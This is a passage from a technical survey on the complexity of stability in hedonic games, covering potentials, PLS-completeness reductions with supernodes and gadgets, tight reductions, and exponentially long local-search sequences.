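Possible and necessary convergence are questions whose answer may be yes or no, whereas a PLS problem asks for a solution that always exists. If the dynamics have a potential, the answer to both questions is yes, and the only remaining problem is to find a stable partition. A sequence of moves that reaches a stable partition proves possible convergence, and one that returns to an earlier partition disproves necessary convergence. But these sequences may be exponentially long, so they do not always give short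 proofs, which is why the theorems establish NP-hardness and coNP-hardness but not membership in NP and coNP.

Without a fast general test for cycles, someone studying a new dynamics tries to prove that a potential exists for a whole class of games, or looks for a small game with a cycle.

### Potentials without symmetry

The hardness theorems allow any values, and restricting the values can rule out cycles. Brandt, Bullinger and Tappe studied individual stability in additively separable games with a single nonnegative value x and any number of different negative values. The sum of utilities is no longer a potential in these games. Suppose an agent has utility −1 in a coalition with five others who each value that agent at 1. If the agent leaves to be alone, it gains 1 and the others lose 5 in total, so the sum falls by 4.

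We can correct for such losses by keeping track of coalition sizes. Suppose an agent leaves a coalition of a members for one that then has b members, counting the mover in both. The sum Q of the squared coalition sizes changes by

b² − (b − 1)² + (a − 1)² − a² = 2(b − a).

All b − 1 members of the joined coalition accept the move, so they must value the mover at x. The a − 1 agents left behind lose at most x each. The sum of utilities S therefore changes by at least the mover's gain plus x(b − a), so S − xQ/2 rises by at least the mover's gain with every move. In the example with five others, S falls by 4 and Q falls by 10, so S − Q/2 rises by 1.

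Brandt, Bullinger and Tappe instead add up the changes in coalition size over a whole sequence, using what they call the Deviation Lemma. If −y is the most negative value and Δ is the smallest gain a mover can have, they show that the number of moves is at most

(2y + 3x) · n(n − 1) / (2Δ).

If agents value friends at 1 and enemies at −1, the bound is 225 moves for ten agents. If they value friends at n and enemies at −1, it is 1,440. The bound is polynomial in both cases, but if the values can have many digits, the potential shows only that the problem is in PLS. Allowing only one nonnegative value is also necessary in general, since the avoidable cycle among three agents used just 0 and 1.

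The same method works for contractual Nash stability if at most one value is zero or negative. It also works when the coalition an agent leaves and the one it joins hold a joint majority vote, if the game has at most two different values. Any move that wins a majority in each coalition separately also wins the joint vote. Dynamics with separate majority votes therefore reach stability in polynomially many moves when friends are worth 1 and enemies −1, although deciding whether they converge is hard when values are unrestricted.

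Convergence proofs do not always give a potential that a computer can use. In an anonymous game, agents care only about the size of their coalition. Brandt and colleagues proved that moves under individual stability always end if each agent has a favourite size and never prefers a size further from it in the same direction. They suppose that a cycle exists and consider the smallest coalition that any agent leaves during it. No agent can leave what remains of that coalition, because it is smaller still, and they show that no agent can join it either. The original coalition can therefore never form again, which contradicts the assumption of a cycle.

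This argument gives neither a score nor a bound on the number of moves. If agents are never indifferent between two sizes, a separate proof gives a bound of O(n³) moves. That proof uses a number that depends on the earlier moves as well as the current partition, so the number would not serve as a PLS score. The polynomial bound still makes a stable partition quick to find. Brandt and colleagues left open whether the number of moves is polynomial when agents can be indifferent.

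*An Entropy Potential for Type-Composition Games* (Alimi, de la Haye and colleagues, 2026) gives a potential for agents who care about the mix of types around them. For example, bakers and millers choose locations, and everyone at a location forms a coalition. Bakers want as many millers per baker as possible, and millers want the opposite. For each location, one counts the different patterns of types that the agents there can form by lining up in a row. The potential is the logarithm of the product of these counts.

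Suppose location v has five bakers and seven millers, and location w has three of each. There are 792 patterns at v and 20 at w, for a product of 15,840. A baker at w has one miller per baker and would have 7/6 after moving to v. The move changes the counts to 1,716 patterns at v and 10 at w, for a product of 17,160. The product grows by a factor of 13/12, which is the number of agents per baker at the mover's new location, 13/6, divided by the number at its old location, 2. The same calculation works for any number of types q, and the potential rises with every improving move.

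The potential lies between 0 and n log q, and each move raises it by at least a constant multiple of 1/n². The agents therefore stop after O(n³ log q) moves, so the potential gives a polynomial bound as well as PLS membership. The argument does not depend on which locations an agent may choose, so it still works if both bakers and millers can use only certain locations. This settled whether the game has a potential, which earlier work had left open even when only bakers were restricted. Alimi and colleagues used ChatGPT to explore candidate potentials, including in the work that led to this one. Such candidates are easy to check by calculating how a single move changes them.

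## Proving that a stability problem is PLS-complete

Finding a stable partition of a symmetric game is in PLS under every veto rule, so a completeness proof needs only a reduction from a known PLS-complete problem. Gairing and Savani considered the rules one at a time in conference papers from 2010 and 2011 and a journal version from 2019. They reduced from local max-cut and FLIP, and much of the work in their proofs is limiting the number of coalitions using only the weights.

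### Nash stability with two supernodes

Local max-cut becomes a party affiliation game when the weights change sign, so finding a stable outcome of a party affiliation game is PLS-complete. To turn such a game into a hedonic game, let V be its set of agents and add two more, s and t, called supernodes. Every agent in V has weight W with each supernode, and the supernodes have weight −M with each other. The weights must satisfy two inequalities:

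W > Σ |w(e)|, summed over all edges e of the original game, and M > |V| · W.

The inequality for M keeps the supernodes in separate coalitions. If they shared one, each would have utility at most |V| · W − M, which is negative, and would leave to be alone.

The inequality for W ensures that every other agent gains by leaving a coalition without a supernode for one that has one. Suppose agent i moves from a coalition A without a supernode to the coalition B that contains s. It gains W and its weights with the original agents in B, and loses its weights with those in A. Since A and B are disjoint, no edge counts twice, so the net gain is at least W − Σ |w(e)|, which is positive.

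Every Nash stable partition therefore has exactly two coalitions, one with s and one with t. Each supernode is worth W to an agent in V, so W cancels when the agent compares the two coalitions. The agent therefore stays only if it would stay in the party affiliation game, so deleting the supernodes from a Nash stable partition gives a stable outcome of the original game, as the reduction requires.

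For example, take three agents with weights xy = −3, yz = −2 and xz = −1. Without supernodes, they would simply stay alone. The absolute values sum to 6, so W can be 7, and M must then exceed 21, so M can be 22. The partition {s,y}, {t,x,z} is Nash stable:

| Agent | Utility now | Utility in the other coalition | Utility alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| y | 7 | 7 − 3 − 2 = 2 | 0 |
| x | 7 − 1 = 6 | 7 − 3 = 4 | 0 |
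| z | 7 − 1 = 6 | 7 − 2 = 5 | 0 |
| s | 7 | 14 − 22 = −8 | 0 |
| t | 14 | 7 − 22 = −15 | 0 |

The only other stable partition is the one that swaps s and t. If x, y and z are all with t, x can raise its utility from 7 − 4 = 3 to 7 by joining s. If x is with s, and y and z are with t, z can raise its utility from 5 to 6 by joining x. If z is with s, and x and y are with t, x can raise its utility from 4 to 6 by joining z. In the corresponding max-cut problem, with weights 3, 2 and 1, the stable split cuts edges of total weight 5, and these three unstable splits cut 0, 4 and 3.

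The same example shows what goes wrong with smaller weights. With M = 20, the grand coalition does not split x, y and z, yet it is Nash stable, since each supernode has utility 21 − 20 = 1 and the others have more. With W = 2 and M = 7, the partition {s,x}, {t,z}, {y} is stable but leaves y on neither side of the cut. Agent y stays alone because it would have utility 2 − 3 = −1 with x and 2 − 2 = 0 with z.

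The hardness also holds for any class of games that includes the symmetric additively separable ones, provided stable partitions still exist. One example is the class of games in which teams of any size have a value.

Restricting which coalitions can form can reduce the need for supernodes. In *Hedonic Games with Graph-restricted Communication*, coalitions must be connected in a network. When that network is a star, every agent except the centre is either with the centre or alone, so the reduction from local max-cut needs only one added agent, the centre. The reduction sets each other agent's value for the centre to the total weight of that agent's edges, and it multiplies the weights between these agents by −2. An agent then prefers being with the centre to being alone exactly when less than half of its edge weight leads to other agents in the centre's coalition.

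With cut weights 3, 2 and 1, the agents x, y and z value the centre at 4, 5 and 3. If y is with the centre, x would get 4 − 6 = −2 by joining them and z would get 3 − 4 = −1, so both stay alone and the split is again y against x and z. *Compensation Design* also adds a single agent in its reduction from local max-cut, an "anchor" that belongs to every equilibrium.

### Consent by the sum of values

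Gairing and Savani (2011), in *Computing stable outcomes in hedonic games with voting-based deviations*, considered coalitions that decide collectively whether an agent may enter or leave. Under a sum rule, a coalition admits a newcomer if its members' values for that agent sum to at least 0, and releases a member if the others' values for that agent sum to at most 0. In one of their examples, agent c is in a coalition with e, who values c at −2, and f, who values c at 1. Agent c has utility −1 and wants to be alone. If every member had a veto, f could keep c in the coalition, but the sum rule lets c leave because the values sum to −1.

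SumCIS is the problem of finding a partition from which no agent can make a move that passes both the entry and exit tests. In a symmetric game, the sum of the members' values for an agent equals that agent's utility in their coalition. An agent can therefore move only if its current utility is at most 0 and its new utility is at least 0.

The entry test does not change which partitions are stable. If an agent would gain by joining a coalition where its utility is negative, its present utility is even lower, so it would also gain by being alone, and an empty coalition has no members to object. The exit test is much more restrictive, because an agent with utility 1 cannot leave even for a coalition where its utility would be 100.

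The supernode weights used for Nash stability fail under the sum rule. In the example, the partition {s,z}, {t,x,y} is stable under this rule but does not correspond to a locally optimal cut. Agent x has utility 7 − 3 = 4 and would have 6 with s and z, but it cannot leave because 4 is positive.

Gairing and Savani solved this by lowering the weights so that any agent who wants to switch sides has negative utility. Let Dᵢ be the total weight of agent i's edges in a max-cut problem with whole-number weights. The game changes the sign of those weights and gives agent i a weight of Dᵢ/2 + 1/4 with each supernode. If i's edges to its own side have total weight p and those to the other side have total weight q, then Dᵢ = p + q, and

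utility now = Dᵢ/2 + 1/4 − p = 1/4 − (p − q)/2,

utility after switching = Dᵢ/2 + 1/4 − q = 1/4 + (p − q)/2.

An agent gains by switching only if p − q is at least 1. In that case, its utility is at most −1/4 before the switch and at least 3/4 after it, so the agent passes both tests. The rule no longer blocks any switch that would improve the cut.

In the example, the supernode weights become 2.25 for x, 2.75 for y and 1.75 for z, and M can be 7. In the partition {s,z}, {t,x,y}, agent x now has utility 2.25 − 3 = −0.75 and would have 2.25 − 1 = 1.25 if it joined s and z, so it can move. The supernodes also remain apart, because in a shared coalition each would have utility at most 6.75 − 7 = −0.25. An agent in a coalition without a supernode has utility at most 0. The utilities it could get by joining s and by joining t sum to at least 1/2, so at least one is positive and the agent can move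 to that supernode's coalition.

SumCIS is therefore PLS-complete, even though it permits few moves. CIS looks similar but has a polynomial-time algorithm. In CIS, a friend can veto a player's departure however much other members dislike the player, whereas in SumCIS their dislike can offset the friend's attachment.

### Individual stability with two coalitions

The reduction with two supernodes also fails for individual stability, because agents can veto entry into their coalition. With W = 7 and M = 22, agent x wants to leave {t,x,y} for {s,z}, but z values x at −1 and vetoes the move. Agent y also wants to join z, and z vetoes that move too. The partition is individually stable but not Nash stable.

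A reduction that uses only two coalitions cannot prove that finding an individually stable partition is PLS-complete, whatever its weights, unless every problem in PLS can be solved in polynomial time. Gairing and Savani give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds such a partition when at most two coalitions may form. If no weights are negative, all agents can form one coalition. Otherwise, the algorithm starts with any split and repeatedly moves an agent that has enemies, meaning agents joined to it by negative weights, if they are all in its own coalition. Each move increases the number of enemy pairs that are separated, so there are at most as many moves as enemy pairs. Every agent with an enemy then has one in the other coalition, and none of these agents can switch, whatever the others do.

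The remaining agents have no enemies, so nobody can keep them out of either side. On each side, the algorithm merges all the agents that have enemies into a single vertex. It then computes a minimum cut between the two merged vertices, which is the set of edges with the smallest total weight whose removal separates them. Standard network-flow methods do this quickly. If a remaining agent could gain by switching sides, the switch would produce a cut of smaller weight, which is impossible because the cut is already minimum.

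Suppose p and q are enemies with weight −1, and the friendships pr, ru and uq have weights 2, 3 and 4. The minimum cut between p and q removes the edge pr, so the partition is {p}, {q, r, u}. Agent r has utility 3 and would have only 2 with p. Agent p would increase its utility from 0 to 2 − 1 = 1 by joining the others, but q refuses.

The algorithm relies on each agent having only one other coalition to move to. With a third coalition, an agent whose enemy blocks one move may still be able to make another. A hardness proof therefore needs at least three coalitions, and it must represent conflict between agents without letting that conflict block the moves it should influence.

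### Party affiliation games with at most one enemy per agent

The proof for individual stability replaces each negative edge with a small group of agents. This works only if no agent has more than one negative edge, so Gairing and Savani first had to prove that party affiliation games remain PLS-complete under that restriction. The usual reduction from local max-cut makes every edge negative, so they reduced from FLIP instead, in which a search raises a circuit's output by flipping one input bit at a time.

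Each agent represents a bit, given by whether it is in coalition 0 or coalition 1. Two agents in a symmetric game influence each other equally, but a circuit's inputs must determine its outputs and not the reverse. Weights that decrease from input to output make the influence run in one direction. If the weight between p and q is 9 and the weight between q and r is 3, then q joins p regardless of r's coalition, and r joins q. A negative weight instead makes an agent choose the opposite coalition.

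NOR gates, whose output is 1 exactly when both inputs are 0, are enough to build any circuit. In one construction, each input has a copy, with weight 81 between them, and each copy has an opponent, with weight −27 between them. The output agent has weight 9 with each opponent and with an agent fixed in coalition 0.

| Inputs | Opponents | Output agent's utility in 0 | Output agent's utility in 1 | Output |
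|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 9 | 18 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 18 | 9 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 27 | 0 | 0 |

Only a copy and its opponent are enemies, so each agent has at most one enemy. The next gate's weights are 27 times smaller, so the weight between its copy and this output agent is 3. Even two such copies have a total weight of only 6, which is too small to outweigh the output agent's preference, which is always at least 9.

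Such gates can compute a circuit's value, but the game must also carry out the search. The construction contains two copies of the FLIP circuit. Each copy has its own input string and computes that string's value and, if one exists, a better neighbouring string. Other agents compare the two values and feed the better neighbour of the higher-valued string into the inputs of the other copy.

Those inputs are hard to change because heavy edges connect them to their gates. Another set of agents therefore acts as flags. When a copy needs new inputs, the flags put its gates one by one into a neutral state, in which the input agents neither gain nor lose from them. The input agents then move according to the much lighter edges that carry the new string. Afterwards, the flags let the gates recompute in the proper order. The updated copy now has the higher value and supplies the next improvement to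 the other copy.

The flags also detect gates whose output is wrong. Without this check, an outcome might be stable while a circuit is still halfway through a computation. Gairing and Savani go through the possible states of the flags and show that, in every stable outcome, both circuits compute correctly and hold the same string. That string has no better neighbour, so it is a local optimum of the FLIP instance.

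In the games this construction produces, no agent is ever indifferent between the two coalitions. Later reductions can therefore add edges with very small weights without changing any original agent's preference.

Nash stability is PLS-complete even if no player has more than one enemy. The proof adds two supernodes that are each other's only enemy. If no player has an enemy, the grand coalition is stable.

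### Replacing the enemies

The 2010 paper proved hardness for a variant of individual stability in which two enemies may also swap coalitions. The 2011 proof removed the need for swaps. It takes a party affiliation game with at most one enemy per agent and replaces each negative edge with a gadget, a small group of agents that reproduces the edge's effect on preferences but not its veto.

Let a and b be enemies, joined by an edge of weight −w. The gadget deletes this edge and adds a stand-in for each player, a′ for a and b′ for b. When b′ is in the coalition opposite b, player a has a reason to join b′, because the edge between them has weight w.

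| Position of a | Original contribution to a's utility | Contribution from b′ |
|---|---|---|
| with b | −w | 0 |
| opposite b | 0 | w |

Both contributions are higher by w, so a's preference between the coalitions does not change. Agent b can no longer refuse a, because no edge connects them. Agent b's preference depends on a′ in the same way.

The stand-ins also control which agents may move. The weight between a and a′ is large and negative, so a′ vetoes any switch by a while a′ is in the coalition opposite a. Agent a becomes free to switch when a′ withdraws to coalition 2, and b becomes free to switch when b′ withdraws to coalition 3.

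At least one stand-in must remain to reproduce the original preferences. Another agent, c, has large negative weights with a′ and b′ and settles in coalition 2 or 3, so at most one stand-in can withdraw. Additional circuits check whether a or b would gain by switching in the original game, and apply small weights that steer a′, b′ and c into the following positions.

| Who would gain by switching | c | a′ | b′ | Who is free |
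|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 2 or 3 | opposite a | opposite b | neither |
| only a | 3 | 2 | opposite b | a |
| only b | 2 | opposite a | 3 | b |
| both, with c in 2 | 2 | opposite a | 3 | b |
| both, with c in 3 | 3 | 2 | opposite b | a |

Suppose a partition is individually stable but some original agent would gain by switching in the party affiliation game. If that agent has no enemies, nobody vetoes its move. Otherwise, its gadget frees one of the agents who would gain, say a. Since a had only one enemy, no other gadget can lock it, and b′ reproduces its original preference, so a would move. Both cases contradict stability. The argument could fail if an agent had two enemies, because one gadget might free it while another kept it locked.

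The circuits that control the gadget cannot contain negative edges, because those would create new vetoes. They can still compute NOR with only positive weights by using a third coalition, 2. A first helper can be in 1 or 2, prefers 2 by default, and joins any input that is in 1. A second helper can be in 0 or 2, prefers 0 by default, and moves to 2 if the first helper is there. The output agent can be in 0 or 1, prefers 1 by default, and moves to 0 if the second helper is there. If both inputs are in 0, both helpers end up in 2 and the output is 1. If either input is in 1, the first helper joins it, the second stays in 0, and the output is 0.

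Supernodes with large negative weights between them keep the coalitions distinct. The construction limits an agent to certain coalitions by giving it equal, large positive weights with the supernodes in those coalitions. Agents a and b can settle in coalition 0 or 1, a′ in 0, 1 or 2, and b′ in 0, 1 or 3.

The 2011 version used four supernodes and did not handle a special case. Under individual stability, a large weight gives an agent a reason to join a supernode, but the agents already there can refuse it. If a′ was in supernode 2 and b′ in supernode 3, both could refuse c. Then c had no supernode to join, and neither a nor b was locked.

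Gairing and Savani later added a fifth supernode and three helper agents. If c cannot enter coalition 2 or 3, it settles in coalition 4. One helper follows it there, which causes the second to move to coalition 1 and the third to coalition 0. These two attract a′, which can enter whichever of coalitions 0 and 1 does not contain a. When a′ leaves coalition 2, c can move in. Finding an individually stable partition is therefore PLS-complete.

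### Voting on entry and exit

Vote-in stability sets a voting threshold for joining a coalition but none for leaving one. In a symmetric game, the newcomer's positive edges to the coalition count as votes in favour and its negative edges as votes against. A threshold of 1 gives individual stability, and Gairing and Savani proved that the problem is also PLS-complete for every lower threshold.

Lower thresholds allow a much simpler construction. It again starts from games in which each agent has at most one enemy, and it adds a group of followers for both agents in each hostile pair. Each follower assigns a small positive value to its leader and an even smaller positive value to the leader's enemy. In a stable partition, each follower is with its leader. If a leader a wants to join the coalition of its enemy b, b objects, but b's followers vote in favour. With nine followers per leader, a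 gets at least 90% of the votes. The followers' values are too small to change the leaders' preferences, and two supernodes limit the number of coalitions as before. At a threshold of 1, no number of followers can overrule b, so individual stability needs the more complicated gadget.

Vote-out stability, which sets a threshold only for exit, is harder to classify because supernodes no longer control the number of coalitions. If an agent is in a pair with a friend, the friend casts the only vote on its exit and blocks it, however much the agent would gain by joining a supernode. Pairs of friends can therefore remain outside the two coalitions that a reduction needs.

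If the rules allow at most k coalitions, the problem is PLS-complete for every k ≥ 2 and every threshold below 1. The construction adds groups of k new agents who dislike each other so strongly that each coalition gets one member from every group. All the original agents slightly dislike the new agents. Suppose k is 2, the threshold is one half, and no original agent has more than five edges. Adding five pairs of new agents then gives each coalition five votes for letting an original agent leave, enough to match any votes against. Both coalitions contain the same number of new agents, so the new agents do not affect which coalition an original agent prefers.

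Requiring votes on both entry and exit can make the problem easy. If both thresholds exceed one half, the number of positive edges inside coalitions minus the number of negative ones rises by at least 1 with each move. The mover has more negative than positive edges to the coalition it leaves, unless it has none there, and more positive than negative edges to the coalition it joins, unless it has none there. It must have edges to at least one of the two, or it would not gain by moving. The agents therefore stop after at most as many moves as there are nonzero edges, however large the weights are.

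The search also takes polynomial time if one threshold is exactly one half and the other is higher. If both are one half, a mover can exchange one positive and one negative edge for another such pair without changing the count, and the complexity is open.

### Which combinations of rules are hard

The table gives the complexity of finding a stable partition in a symmetric game when the number of coalitions is unrestricted. Vote thresholds are strictly between 0 and 1.

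| Exit rule | Free entry | Entry by sum | Every member can veto entry | Entry by vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free exit | complete (Nash stability) | complete | complete (individual stability) | complete |
| Exit by sum | complete | complete (SumCIS) | polynomial | open |
| Every member can veto exit | polynomial (contractual Nash stability) | polynomial | polynomial (CIS) | polynomial |
| Exit by vote | open | open | polynomial | polynomial if both thresholds are at least ½ and one is higher; otherwise open |

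Free entry and entry by sum always give the same result because the entry test does not affect stability. Every problem in the row with vetoes on exit is polynomial because an agent who joins a friend can no longer leave. When every member can veto entry, the problem is also polynomial if exit is decided by sum or vote. Agents who start alone then form coalitions without enemies, in which each agent has at least one friend, so nobody passes the exit test and each agent moves at most once.

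Three gaps remain for votes and sums: exit by vote with free entry, exit by sum with entry by vote, and votes on both sides at the lower thresholds. Individual stability with at most three or at most four coalitions is also open, since a polynomial algorithm exists for two coalitions and the hardness proof uses five. In the 2019 journal version, Gairing and Savani still described the classification as "almost complete". No later result appears to have closed these gaps. Zech and Bullinger's theorems on voting rules do not, because they concern convergence in games without symmetry.

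Gairing and Savani also asked what happens if each agent has only a few edges. Local max-cut is hard even with at most five edges per vertex, but these reductions do not prove the same for agents with few edges, because they add supernodes that have an edge to every other agent.

Later papers have mostly changed the problem. *Hedonic Games with Fixed-Size Coalitions*, by Bilo, Monaco and Moscardelli, fixes the number and sizes of the coalitions and has agents move by swapping places. Finding an assignment that no permitted swap improves is still PLS-complete.

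Restricting which agents can form a coalition affects the stability notions differently. The reduction with one central agent shows that Nash stability remains PLS-complete on a star. For individual stability, *Hedonic Games with Graph-restricted Communication* gives a polynomial-time algorithm whenever the network has no cycles, even for preferences that are neither additive nor symmetric. The algorithm works from the ends of the network towards a chosen root. Each agent joins the best coalition below it that will accept it, or stays alone. Neighbours below can then join that agent's coalition if they want to and its members agree. In total, the agents make O(n⁴) comparisons between coalitions.

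Requiring a stable partition to be close to an existing one can turn an easy search problem into an NP-complete one. In *Stability Under Valuation Updates in Coalition Formation*, Frank, Novaković and Romen (2026) start with a stable partition of a symmetric game and change the value between one pair of agents. They ask whether moving at most k agents can produce a partition that is stable under the new values. This is NP-complete for all four standard stability notions, even if the only values are −1, 0 and 1. With these values, improving moves always reach some stable partition in polynomial time. The limit k makes the problem hard, because there may be no stable partition within k moves of the old one.

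## What a PLS classification says about the number of moves

A PLS-completeness proof concerns the difficulty of computing a stable partition by any method. Agents who move one at a time follow one particular method, so the proof does not by itself show how many moves they will make. People often merge three statements about a class of games:

- No polynomial-time algorithm finds a stable partition in every game.
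- In infinitely many games, some sequence of moves to a stable partition is exponentially long.
- In infinitely many games, there is a start from which every sequence of moves to a stable partition is exponentially long.

PLS-completeness supports the statement about algorithms only if some problem in PLS has no polynomial-time algorithm, which nobody has proved. The statements about sequences can be proved without that assumption. *Exponential Local Search in Bounded-Occurrence MAX-CSP* calls them the is-exp property, which means that some sequence is exponentially long, and the all-exp property, which means that every sequence from some start is exponentially long. A sequence is exponentially long if it has at least 2 to the power N^(1/k) steps, where N is the length of the input and k is a fixed whole number. With k = 2 and an input of a million bits, the minimum is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps.

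The is-exp property leaves open whether a coordinator could pick a shorter sequence. The all-exp property rules this out, at least from certain starts.

### What completeness alone implies

Suppose that agents start alone and an efficient rule, such as "the agent with the most to gain goes next", picks each move. If PLS contains a hard problem, completeness implies that the rule sometimes needs more than polynomially many moves to reach stability. Otherwise, a computer could simulate the rule and solve a PLS-complete problem in polynomial time. The number of moves need not be exponential, and a short sequence may exist that no efficient rule finds.

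The games in the hardness proof for Nash stability have short sequences of improving moves that end in a stable partition. The weight W between each original agent and the supernodes s and t is so large that an agent who is alone gains by joining either supernode, whoever else is in its coalition. A coordinator who already knows a stable partition can therefore send each agent to the supernode it belongs with in that partition, and the process ends after one move per agent.

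In the example with weights xy = −3, yz = −2, xz = −1 and W = 7, y joins s, x joins t, and z joins t and x. These three moves produce the stable partition {s,y}, {t,x,z}. But the coordinator must find a stable partition before giving the instructions, and finding one is the PLS-complete problem.

### Tight reductions

An ordinary PLS reduction only has to translate local optima into local optima, so it can lose all information about the steps that lead to them. Schäffer and Yannakakis introduced a stricter kind in 1991. A reduction from L to K, with its functions f for inputs and g for solutions, is tight if, for every input x of L, there is a set R of solutions of f(x) that meets three conditions:

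1. R contains every local optimum of f(x).
2. For every solution p of x, a polynomial-time algorithm can construct a solution q in R that g translates into p.
3. If an improving sequence leads from one member of R to another without passing through a third, then g translates the two into the same solution of x, or into two solutions such that one improving step leads from the first to the second.

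Suppose every improving sequence from p to a local optimum of x is exponentially long. We construct q and follow any improving sequence from q to a local optimum of f(x). This sequence starts in R, and it ends in R because R contains all the local optima of f(x). Applying g to each member of R in the sequence gives an improving sequence from p to a local optimum of x. That sequence is exponentially long by assumption, and the sequence from q is at least as long. Tight reductions therefore preserve the all-exp property.

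A simple counting problem has the all-exp property. Its solutions are the numbers from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1, each number is its own score, and the only neighbour of s is s + 1. Local search from 0 takes 2ⁿ − 1 steps, although an algorithm could write down the last number immediately. Schäffer and Yannakakis proved that every problem in PLS, including this one, has a tight reduction to local max-cut. Tight reductions preserve the all-exp property, so local max-cut has it too. The reduction may turn n bits into an input of length n³, for example, so the definition of "exponentially long" allows a root in the exponent.

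Tight reductions also show how hard it is to predict where local search ends. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Finding a local optimum that local search reaches from a given start is in PSPACE, because following the search requires storing only the current solution. Schäffer and Yannakakis proved that this task is PSPACE-complete for local max-cut, which means it is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE.

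The hardness arises because local search can simulate a computation with limited memory. A computation that uses m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ states, so it either stops within that many steps or repeats itself forever. We can turn it into a local search problem by adding a clock. A solution consists of the memory contents and a clock reading, the score is the clock reading, and the only neighbour is the next state with the clock one step later. Local search from the initial state carries out the computation, so predicting the local optimum it reaches would reveal the result. Finding some local optimum is still trivial, because any solution with the clock at its limit is one. A tight reduction translates every sequence from q into a sequence from p, so it also carries over the hardness of predicting the optimum reached.

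### Which reductions to stability problems are tight

The reduction from local max-cut to party affiliation games negates every weight and leaves the improving steps unchanged. It is tight, with R containing all solutions.

The reduction to Nash stability with two supernodes, s and t, is also tight. Let R be the set of partitions into two coalitions with one supernode each. Every Nash stable partition is in R, and we can turn any split of the original agents into a partition in R by adding s to one side and t to the other.

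We now check that moves from R stay in R. An original agent in a partition in R has positive utility, because W exceeds everything else, so it does not leave to be alone. A supernode has utility at least 0 and would have negative utility if it joined the other supernode. So only original agents can move, and only by changing sides. These moves are exactly the improving moves of the party affiliation game.

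Suppose the agents in the example start from {s}, {t,x,y,z}, with a weight of −22 between the supernodes. Agent x joins s and gains 4, and then z joins them and gains 1. The corresponding cuts have weights 0, 4 and 5.

Symmetric games therefore have the all-exp property under Nash stability. In some of these games, agents who start from certain pairs of coalitions need exponentially many moves, whichever agent moves at each step. Short sequences from the singleton partition are still possible because the all-exp property concerns particular starts. Finding a Nash stable partition that the agents reach from a given start is also PSPACE-complete.

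The same choice of R fails for SumCIS, in which a coalition admits or releases an agent according to the sum of its members' values. That reduction uses smaller supernode weights, which are 2.25 for x, 2.75 for y and 1.75 for z. An agent can now gain by leaving a supernode to be alone. From {s}, {t,x,y,z}, the following moves are possible:

| Move | Mover's utility before | Mover's utility after |
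|---|---|---|
| z leaves to be alone | −1.25 | 0 |
| x joins s | −0.75 | 2.25 |
| z joins s and x | 0 | 0.75 |

While z is alone there are three coalitions, so the intermediate partitions are outside R. When the sequence returns to R, both x and z have changed sides, but one step of local max-cut moves only one vertex, so the third condition fails. Another choice of R, or another reduction, might still work. SumCIS is PLS-complete either way, but this reduction does not immediately give long sequences.

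Tightness is much harder to check for the individual stability reduction. Between two moves of the original agents, its stand-ins, helpers and circuits can make many moves in many different orders, and a proof of tightness would have to cover them all. PLS-completeness on its own gives only the conditional result that no efficient rule for choosing moves is always fast.

Two PLS-complete problems can take very different numbers of moves to solve in the same game. Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games*, compare pure Nash equilibria with pure perfect equilibria, which must remain reasonable when players occasionally choose an action by mistake. Finding either kind is PLS-complete. Yet Anagnostides and colleagues construct games in which players who repeatedly choose best responses reach a Nash equilibrium in polynomially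 many moves but need exponentially many to reach a perfect one. They also construct games in which the opposite is true.

### Long sequences in an easy problem

A problem can have the all-exp property even though another method solves it quickly. The counting problem is an artificial example, but *Exponential Local Search in Bounded-Occurrence MAX-CSP* gives an example with a very simple structure. The variables form a path, and each takes one of five values. Each pair of neighbours has a table of scores for every combination of their values, and one end variable also has a small table of its own. The aim is to maximise the total score, and each step changes one variable.

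For every n ≥ 1, the paper constructs a path of 2n + 1 variables and a starting assignment from which local search takes exactly 2ⁿ⁺³ − 7 steps. At each step only one change improves the score, always by 1, so there is only one possible sequence of steps.

The smallest path has three variables, b₀, a and b₁, and takes nine steps. The variable a takes the values A to E, and the other two take the values 0 to 4.

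| Step | b₀ | a | b₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | A | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | A | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | B | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | B | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | C | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | C | 3 |
| 6 | 1 | D | 3 |
| 7 | 0 | D | 3 |
| 8 | 0 | E | 3 |
| 9 | 0 | E | 1 |

The middle variable controls b₀. At A it holds b₀ at 0, at B it lets b₀ rise to 1, and at C it holds b₀ at 1. At D, returning b₀ to 0 earns a bonus, and at E the middle variable holds b₀ at 0 again. So b₀ has to rise to 1 and return to 0 before b₁ can reach 1.

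In a longer path, the last variable of a shorter path takes the place of b₀. Changing that variable from 0 to 1 takes the shorter path's entire sequence of steps, and changing it back takes as many again. The bonus makes the steps back improvements too. Each added pair of variables therefore doubles the number of steps and adds seven, which gives 9, 25, 57 and so on.

With n = 30, the path has 61 variables and local search takes 8,589,934,585 steps. Dynamic programming finds the best assignment by examining only 1,500 combinations of values, 25 for each of the 60 neighbouring pairs. It goes along the path and records, for each value of the current variable, the best total score so far.

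Dynamic programming solves the problem in this example in polynomial time despite its long sequences of moves, so if the problem were PLS-complete, everything in PLS could be solved in polynomial time. A proof that agents may make exponentially many moves is therefore not evidence that a stable partition is hard to compute. Under contractual individual stability, for example, agents can make exponentially many moves before they reach a stable partition, but a polynomial-time algorithm can find one.

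Linear programming, which maximises a linear function over a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, now offers a parallel. The simplex method moves from corner to corner along the edges until no neighbouring corner is better. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that OpenAI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture in November 2026, which means that some of these solids have two corners with no route of polynomial length along the edges between them. Therefore, no rule for choosing edges can guarantee that this kind of simplex method takes polynomially many steps, although other methods have solved linear programs in polynomial time for decades.

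Huiberts considers the practical relevance limited. The smallest solid in the construction has about 10 to the power 10¹⁹ dimensions, and real simplex programs slightly perturb the problem, which provably avoids the difficulty.

### How few connections are enough

The number of values per variable or edges per vertex determines which of the three statements hold. The table gives results for the constraint problem, in which each variable appears in at most two constraints, and for local max-cut.

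| Problem | Polynomial-time algorithm | Is-exp property | All-exp property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints, two values | yes | no | no |
| Constraints, three or four values | yes | yes | open |
| Constraints, five or more values | yes | yes | yes |
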